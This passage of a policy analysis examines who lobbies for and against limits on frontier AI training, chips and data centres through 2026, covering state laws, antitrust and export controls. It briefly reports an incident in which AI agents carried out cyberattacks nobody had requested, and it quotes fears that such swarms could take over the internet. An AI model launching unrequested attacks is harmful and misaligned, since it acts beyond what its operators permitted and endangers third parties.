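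National security is a larger gap. Stigler mocked the claim that oil quotas served national defence, because a tariff would have protected domestic supply and given the profits to the treasury. But the United States restricted Nvidia's sales to China in 2023 and again in 2025, at a heavy cost to one of the world's richest companies. Security officials are also likely to oppose any limit that binds only their own country. They might be more open to a freeze that kept America's lead over China in installed chips at about seven to one, but that would give China a reason to refuse it.

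A policy is also hard to classify when nobody knows who will lose from it. DeLong reports this objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, and it applies strongly to a training cap. If the main harm turns out to be slower progress, the people who lose most are those who would have used better models, and like the beneficiaries, they can't identify themselves.

Politics also changes who pays for a policy, so *Assessing the Lay of the Land* sorts policies by which side has organised rather than by how the costs are spread. In 1935 neither side of the Social Security debate was well organised, but retired people now defend the programme fiercely. If a government auctioned chip permits and paid the proceeds to every household, a freeze might gain similar defenders.

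### Predictions to test

The lobbying record can check the following predictions:

- **Users:** Ordinary customers spend little against chip limits. Groups that speak for them mostly get their money from suppliers or already existed for another purpose. A large campaign that users paid for themselves would count against Olson.
- **Developers:** The leaders favour caps that bind every rival and spare existing models, and they resist caps that bind only them. If they fight both equally hard, the entry-barrier argument fails.
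- **Chipmakers:** They oppose training caps despite the small direct loss, then soften when a stock limit becomes a serious alternative.
- **Hyperscalers:** They fight auctioned permits much harder than free ones.
- **Timing:** Strict caps advance soon after an alarming incident or under a prominent sponsor, and opponents ask for delay. A cap that passed quietly without either would count against Wilson.
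- **Place:** Opponents of data centres win more often in local decisions than in national legislatures.
- **Security:** Chip limits that security officials support survive industry opposition more often than limits that rest on safety or consumer arguments. If industry defeats both at the same rate, Stigler's view of regulation needs less correction than the export controls suggest.

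## Who has fought rules on frontier developers

No government has capped training, so these predictions can only be tested against milder rules. The closest cases are American state bills that use a compute threshold to decide which developers must take extra precautions.

### SB 1047 and its veto

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to publish a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The bill set no limit on model size, and no model known at the time met its thresholds.

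OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi criticised it separately. Its supporters included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Elon Musk also supported it, although it would have covered his company, xAI.

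In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill in return for changes, and in August Wiener accepted many of them. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalty for lying to regulators, and amended the bill so that the attorney general could not sue a developer for negligence unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

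Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that a rule aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of academics to study the question, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill.

SB 1047 is evidence against the prediction that leading developers favour rules that bind every rival. The bill would have applied to any large developer doing business in California, which is practically all of them, yet the strongest companies of 2024 opposed it. The two developers that came round to it, Anthropic and xAI, were challengers at the time.

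### What later laws gave up and got back

The academics' report appeared in June 2025 and recommended transparency, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 came next.

| Law | Who owes the main duties | Dropped on the way | Duties in the final law |
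|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (signed September 2025) | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and yearly revenue above $500 million | Independent audits, along with SB 1047's shutdown duty and its liability for careless developers | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection; fines of up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act, New York (signed December 2025, in force from January 2027) | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines of up to $30 million | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that |
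| SB 315, Illinois (signed July 2026) | Large frontier developers | – | Similar to SB 53, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The two duties closest to a training cap, being able to shut a model down and withholding a dangerous one, disappeared. Disclosure requirements survived every negotiation. Audit requirements were dropped from SB 53 but returned in Illinois, so the laws have not weakened with every round.

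A revenue threshold of $500 million also spares start-ups, which counts against the view that the leading developers wrote these laws to keep newcomers out. But SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier. This makes Newsom's objection to SB 1047 look stronger than it did when he made it.

Industry has lost some of these fights. In 2025 it backed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, and the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

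### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta reported roughly $26 million and Google's parent, Alphabet, more than $10 million. The Meta and Alphabet totals also cover privacy, child safety, competition and tax, so they overstate how much Meta and Google spend on AI rules.

Three million dollars is very little compared with what a real cap would cost. By the earlier estimate, the whole budget would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the example training cap by about a tenth of a percentage point. The most likely reason OpenAI and Anthropic did not spend more is that nobody in Congress was close to passing a cap.

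Campaign money is much larger. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants light national rules in place of state laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its biggest backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own committees, which work on state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. On these initial figures, opponents of state rules have more than nine times as much money, although Public First Action also has other donors.

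Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Wilson's theory helps explain the choice. If a rule with scattered beneficiaries depends on a skilled sponsor, defeating one sponsor also discourages the next. But in its advertisements against Bores, the committee focused on his past work for the data company Palantir and said little about AI, so wins and losses in such races are weak evidence of what voters think about AI rules.

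Brockman's gift also shows that treating a company as a single actor can be misleading. OpenAI's president was funding efforts to stop state rules in the same year that its chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed a slowdown.

### The developers ask for a slower pace

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers.

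Amodei set out a plan on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm as badly behaved and more capable could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

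1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. In this plan, "pacing" means giving companies time to make models safe and having evaluators confirm that they did. Amodei says it does not mean halting training, so it is much looser than the example training cap.

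*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported the two men's support the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), even though his chief scientist had signed the July statement. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

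President Trump rejected the idea of an AI slowdown on Sunday, September 13, saying that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He conceded that guardrails were possible, but his main concern was staying ahead of China.

Sixteen days later, Trump hosted the companies at the White House to sign an accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The one-page accord calls for four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and independent board-level supervision, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it. Amodei described it as "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated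 the matter as settled. Meta could sign it and still oppose a coordinated slowdown because the accord leaves each company to police itself.

Anthropic drafted a bill that was weaker than the regulation it had called for in speeches. On October 16, Politico published the draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

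By November 30, Amodei's position had hardened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes five principles for federal law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He now wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states may exceed, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they have obeyed the rules. The blogger and long-time critic Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points but still finds Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

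The speed limit is a waiting period. After a developer trains a model that advances the frontier, it has to wait before using that model in research to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. For the law, Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes from a Reuters report. Suppose a company advances the frontier four times a year:

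- with a 14-day wait, it does its research with an older model for 56 days a year
- with a 60-day wait, for 240 days
- with a 90-day wait, for 360 days, so its researchers are nearly always one model behind

A waiting period slows research but hardly affects customers, who could still use the new model once the company released it. It is also easier to check than a training cap, since an embedded evaluator can see which model the researchers are using. But it does not stop a company from training a much larger model.

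### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

A developer that slows down alone pays the whole cost, while others get most of any gain in safety. Its rivals carry on, so the world may be no safer. Lawfare, a law and national security site, quotes Anthropic's commitment that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Verification matters because a company that stopped while a rival secretly continued would lose customers for nothing.

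Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is half of it. So a developer can slow down alone, at least briefly, and investors did not punish Anthropic for doing so, since its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. But Anthropic wants the law to make every developer wait four to six times as long, which suggests that it does not expect to wait that long unless its rivals do too.

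### The antitrust obstacle

American law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat the worst kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning they hear no justification. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A pact to improve products more slowly resembles a pact to limit output, and its members cannot be sure which test a court would apply. Companies that lose a private case pay three times the damage.

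Within a week of Amodei's essay, on September 18, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged harm would fall on paid subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and contains no leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic was already some weeks old. The plaintiffs, who do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, present the request for a waiver as proof that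 the companies knew the antitrust risk, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

This is the only case so far of AI customers fighting a slowdown, and it fits Olson's theory better than it might seem. Lawyers in a class action typically work for a share of the award, and they represent millions of people who never have to organise or pay. Triple damages make that share large enough to attract lawyers.

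A legal training cap would largely remove the problem, because a company that obeys a statute is not making an agreement with its rivals. The complaint stresses that no agency has compelled the conduct. Developers who want a slowdown therefore have a reason, unrelated to keeping newcomers out, to ask for regulation.

As a smaller remedy, Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reissue guidance on cooperation between competitors and promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. This guidance would help with shared testing but probably not with a pact to stop training, and it cannot prevent a private lawsuit. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, but Congress had enacted none by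 the time of the lawsuit.

Business opinion is unsettled. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel, or whether companies need special protection.

### Do such rules protect the leaders?

Many officials and commentators think the developers want protection from competition. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts that companies are sincere when they ask for more regulation and for permission to agree on limits at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing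 of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge from the right and argues that Amodei's fears would conveniently crush his competitors.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more careful. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but objects that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares, so it should not set the pace, whether or not its fears are genuine. His objection applies just as strongly to the White House accord, under which the companies supervise themselves.

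The evidence on motive is mixed. A slowdown among the leaders would help followers catch up, unless the rules bound the followers too. Meta, which was furthest behind, resisted it, but Musk supported it even though his company was also behind. If Anthropic mainly wanted protection from competitors, it is odd that Amodei would leave companies open to lawsuits and stricter state laws, since both threaten the leader at least as much as its rivals. The October draft fits the critics' case much better because its blocking power is weak and it overrides state laws. It looks like what a company would write if it expected regulation and preferred a mild version.

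### What the public thinks

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Earlier polls that asked different questions also found majorities for caution. In 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. A Gallup survey in 2025 found 80 percent in favour of keeping safety rules even if they slowed AI development.

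Poll results on a particular law depend heavily on who asks. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute found that 70 percent of respondents supported SB 1047 and 13 percent opposed it. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which was fighting the bill and described it very differently, 28 percent supported it and 46 percent opposed it. The general feeling that AI is moving too fast is probably real, since several pollsters have found it with different wording, but legislators cannot infer from it how voters will react to a specific rule once opponents have described it to them.

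None of these polls measures how many people would change their vote over the issue, and Wilson's theory depends on that number. The 64 percent majority is the diffuse beneficiary he described, and so far it has mostly relied on bill sponsors such as Wiener and Bores, advocacy groups and dissenting employees to act for it.

### How the predictions fared

The prediction about developers held in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits that would also bind their rivals, but it failed in 2024, when OpenAI and Google fought a bill that would have done so while it awaited the governor's decision. It is still unknown whether leading developers would insist on sparing their existing models, because no proposal under consideration has threatened those models.

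Wilson's theory predicts that strict caps need a shock or a prominent sponsor. SB 1047 had a prominent sponsor but no shock. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it and ordered a study. The milder laws of 2025 passed without a shock, which suggests that disclosure rules are easier to pass than Wilson's theory implies. The OpenAI incident of 2026 was a shock, though it had no victims, and it has led to a voluntary accord but no federal statute. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks major legislation is unlikely until something worse happens.

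Trump turned down the developers' request on national security grounds, after weighing it against the US lead over China, although three of the companies building America's frontier models supported it. Stigler's view that industries generally get the regulation they want cannot easily explain that. His view fits the antitrust exemption better, where officials suspect the industry of wanting what Stigler would predict but have so far refused to grant it.

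## Who has fought limits on chips and data centres

No government has frozen its own stock of AI chips. The closest measures are American rules on selling chips to China, which hold down another country's stock, and local rules on data centres, which restrict where companies can put the chips they buy.

### The chipmakers and the defence bill

The US loosened its controls on chip sales to China in 2025 before tightening them. In August the government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell cut-down AI chips such as the H20 in China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump allowed sales of the much faster H200 for 25 percent. Members of Congress from both parties wanted tighter controls and tried to attach their bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. The 2026 entries below follow Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves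 to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

| Bill | What it would do | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China | Congress left it out of the defence bill in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
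| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or stock checks for AI chips shipped abroad | Same |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching rules | Same |

Nvidia publicly attacked the GAIN AI Act, arguing that it would stifle competition, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. The company also said the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist, because Nvidia never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. That argument would have been harder to make in 2026, when even Amazon expected to run short. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the company's case to Trump in person, and lawmakers dropped the bill at about the same time, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*.

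The bill's sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Banks was Nvidia's opponent on the bill, and US disclosure forms report a company's total lobbying spending without dividing it by bill, so outsiders can't know exactly what Nvidia or AMD spent on chip exports. Still, $5 million is very little compared with the sales at stake. Faisal puts Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips in China at $2.4 billion in one recent quarter. If half of that is profit, $5 million would pay for itself by raising the chance of keeping a year of such sales by about a tenth of a percentage point.

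Major technology companies opposed the chipmakers on the GAIN AI Act. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly backed the act and that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it did too. Both companies buy Nvidia's chips in enormous numbers, and the act would have given them priority over Chinese customers. Anthropic also supported it. Like Stigler's livestock farmers, these companies were organised customers resisting a supplier, but this time the supplier, Nvidia, won with help from the White House.

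The fight resumed in July 2026, when Senator Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the next defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By September, Nvidia and AMD were pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026).

### How Nvidia lost influence in Congress

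In November 2026 Huang resigned after news of his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The news damaged Nvidia's standing in Congress almost immediately. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that chip legislation had become more likely (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, giving them the last approval they needed from congressional leaders (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). An advocate of the bills estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of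 them would pass (Marketplace, *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026).

Huang kept his access to the president, who called him twice while he was out of the job. But Trump wants the defence bill for other reasons, including money for the war with Iran, so he is unlikely to veto it over chips.

Wilson's theory explains much of this, since a shock revived bills that a concentrated interest had been holding back. But the shock was unrelated to the dangers of AI, and the AI OVERWATCH Act had already been in the Senate's text for four months when the shock came.

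Nvidia also softened its position, as the theory predicts a chipmaker will when the alternative is worse. Huang told senators that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The company announced that cloud firms outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps to locate chips. Banks said at the hearing that Huang now claimed to favour the bill he had fought. Huang still argued that American companies should be free to sell older chips abroad, so he conceded less than his change of tone suggests.

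### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies can avoid export controls by renting chips in other countries. On November 16, 2026, within days of Huang's resignation, the Commerce Department announced a rule against this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement (BIS 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The bureau, which usually regulates Nvidia, had therefore lost control of the policy.

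An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s

That many chips would take about five months to reach the example training cap of 10^25 FLOP. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that they must also identify their end users, and that the House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

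The rule favours American cloud companies. It adds licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sale. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Americans who rent computing may also have gained, since the computing foreign customers gave up probably helped lower rental prices in November.

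### Limits on a rival find allies

All of these measures take chips from Chinese competitors and leave more for American companies, which is why Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic could support them at no cost to themselves. The example chip freeze would instead stop those three companies' own growth and raise the rents they pay.

The security argument for export controls also counts against a freeze that binds only the United States. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling, remote access and H200 sales would raise the American lead over China in computing from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027. If the United States instead froze its stock at 22 million H100-equivalents while China's 3 million grew 2.5-fold a year, China would catch up in a little over two years. China would struggle to grow that fast under export controls, but officials who want a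 larger lead are unlikely to accept even a slowly shrinking one.

Anthropic links its support for export controls to limits at home. As Rhodium Group explains the reasoning, AI that improves itself may be dangerous enough to need a speed limit, and the United States can accept one only if China slows as well. On this view, tight export controls are a condition for a training cap. Huang and others reply that the controls push China to build its own chips and end its dependence on American ones. Rhodium's own scenarios are compatible with his argument. Even with strict enforcement, the American lead falls to 5-fold by 2030 if China succeeds in expanding its chip production, and it reaches 17-fold if China does not.

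The record since May 2025 only weakly supports the earlier prediction that chip limits backed by security officials survive industry opposition more often than other limits. Nvidia helped defeat the GAIN AI Act and won the right to sell the H200, in both cases against senators who cited national security. It began to lose when its chief executive became a security concern himself.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

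On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and in 40 of them the data centres lost. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, gives these results among others:

| State | Result |
|---|---|
| Ohio | 21 measures, including outright bans in Granville, Urbana and Piqua and bans above 25 megawatts in Sunbury and Defiance |
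| Illinois | Seven measures, all against data centres; some were only advisory |
| California and Florida | One community in each banned new data centres |
| Nevada | Voters refused to allow data centres in one valley |
| New Jersey | Voters opposed data centres in an advisory question |
| Wisconsin | Any development costing over $450 million now needs voters' approval in one community |
| North Dakota | Harwood rejected extra reviews for large industrial projects |

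Counts of data centre measures depend on what is included. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) reports that Fortune found 45, with Harwood the only town to vote in favour.

Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project (Greenwood 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre that Applied Digital was already allowed to build there. The mayor, who opposed the measure, denied that the vote was simply a referendum on data centres. Residents who had promoted the measure blamed a campaign by its opponents for the result (Minot Daily News 2026, *Residents challenge narrative behind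 data center vote*).

A record of 40 to 1 overstates how unpopular data centres are, since measures like these mostly reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Still, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan residents' movement, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages and won all ten, several with more than 70 percent of the vote. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

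The industry lost despite its spending. Build American AI, an affiliate of the Leading the Future committees that had opposed Alex Bores in New York, spent at least $2.54 million on television advertising in Ohio, according to an analysis Ruddock cites. Investors and AI executives funded its pro-AI campaign, as Olson's theory would predict. Customers of AI companies, who would pay more if data centres became scarce, ran no visible campaign.

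Voters opposed data centres for local reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Neither lists the danger of advanced AI. The Ohio bans would do little about that danger, because a site just under their 25-megawatt threshold can run about 25,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in under five days.

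### Unions, power companies and town halls

Building workers have mostly sided with the data centre industry, which gives them jobs. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes them as increasingly opposed to white-collar workers, many of whom have joined the backlash. The left-wing magazine argues that the unions could use the public's hostility to win better terms on safety and job protection. Unions would probably still fight a freeze, but a divided labour movement would fight it less forcefully.

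Regulated power companies earn a return on what they build, so they have reason to welcome large new customers, as long as those customers stay. AEP Ohio wants the business without the risk, so it requires data centres to pay for most of the power they reserve. The Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act, a Senate bill from February 2026, would be worse for utilities because it would make data centres bring their own power source.

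Georgia voters have been replacing the state's utility regulators, and ties to state regulators were supposed to be power companies' main source of influence. In December 2025 the state's Public Service Commission let Georgia Power add nearly 10 gigawatts of capacity, mostly for data centres. Democrats had just won two seats on the commission, which Republicans had controlled for decades. Ruddock reports that they won a third in November 2026, which gave them a majority.

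Local governments often want data centres because they pay property tax and use few public services. Harwood's council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for Applied Digital in 2025. Such support helps to explain why residents elsewhere turned to ballot measures, since an amendment to a city's charter binds the council as well as the developer. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) mentions complaints that local leaders negotiate data centre deals without enough transparency.

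Technology companies have tried to reduce opposition to data centres by offering to pay more. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay electricity rates that cover the full cost of serving its data centres and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. If enough companies do this, opposition over electricity bills should weaken while the number of chips keeps growing.

### What a refused data centre costs

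There seems to be no published estimate of the jobs and tax revenue that the November measures will cost. Estimates of what data centres bring in depend heavily on who paid for them:

- The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for a study by the accounting firm PwC. It credits data centres with 4.7 million American jobs and $162.7 billion in taxes in 2023, counting suppliers and everything that workers spend their wages on.
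- Virginia's legislative auditors, whom the state pays, found about 74,000 jobs a year in the state with the most data centres. Most came from construction. A typical building of 250,000 square feet needs about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and about 50 once it is running.
- Good Jobs First, a non-profit that campaigns against corporate subsidies, calculates that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost the state a projected $3.3 billion.

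The auditors have the least stake in the answer. By their figures, if each of the 40 votes had stopped one typical building, the towns would lose about 2,000 permanent jobs and 60,000 temporary ones. These totals show only the rough proportion of permanent to temporary jobs, because many of the towns had no project to lose and some proposed sites are far larger than Virginia's typical building. Construction workers would lose the most, but they would lose nothing if the developer built in the next county instead.

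A town that refuses a data centre gives up property tax revenue, but its state may be better off if state law would have exempted the centre's chips from sales tax.

### Why the national stock need not shrink

Factory output and company budgets determine how many AI chips the industry sells. A local ban does not reduce that number, because a chip that cannot go to Sunbury can go to another town. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American data centre projects that local opposition had blocked by March 2025 and $46 billion that it had delayed. Opposition has grown since, but the industry now spends far more than those amounts in a year.

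Delays affect the running stock of chips more than refusals do. By the earlier inventory, taking six months to install chips instead of three would have cut the running stock at the end of 2025 by a quarter, even with the same sales. Refusals in many places at once could add three months to the search for sites.

Only a moratorium that covers a whole country would come close to a stock limit. Several politicians now want one:

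- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop construction until Congress passes safeguards for workers, communities and the safety of AI itself.
- Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, urged his party in November to adopt a moratorium before it lost its majority.
- Leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium the following week, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).
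- The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses in their states.

Congress has enacted none of this, so the prediction that opponents win more often in towns than in national legislatures has held so far. There is more bipartisan support than one would expect from Wilson's theory, and the public has not divided neatly by party the way it did over the collapse of FTX.

A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid by moving. In its first year, the example chip freeze would prevent about 25 gigawatts of data centres in the United States. The Emirates' planned five-gigawatt campus and the 3.5 gigawatts that Malaysia expected by 2027 could together hold about a third of that, even if both were finished and empty. Owners could still add computing by refilling old buildings with newer chips. These use roughly a quarter less power per H100-equivalent, so about a third more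 computing could fit in the same building.

Residents may not campaign for a national moratorium for long, because a local ban gives people worried about their town's water and quiet most of what they want. Olson's theory explains why the residents of Granville could organise, and it also suggests why they might stop campaigning once they had won. A coalition for a lasting freeze would need people who object to the chips wherever the data centres are built.
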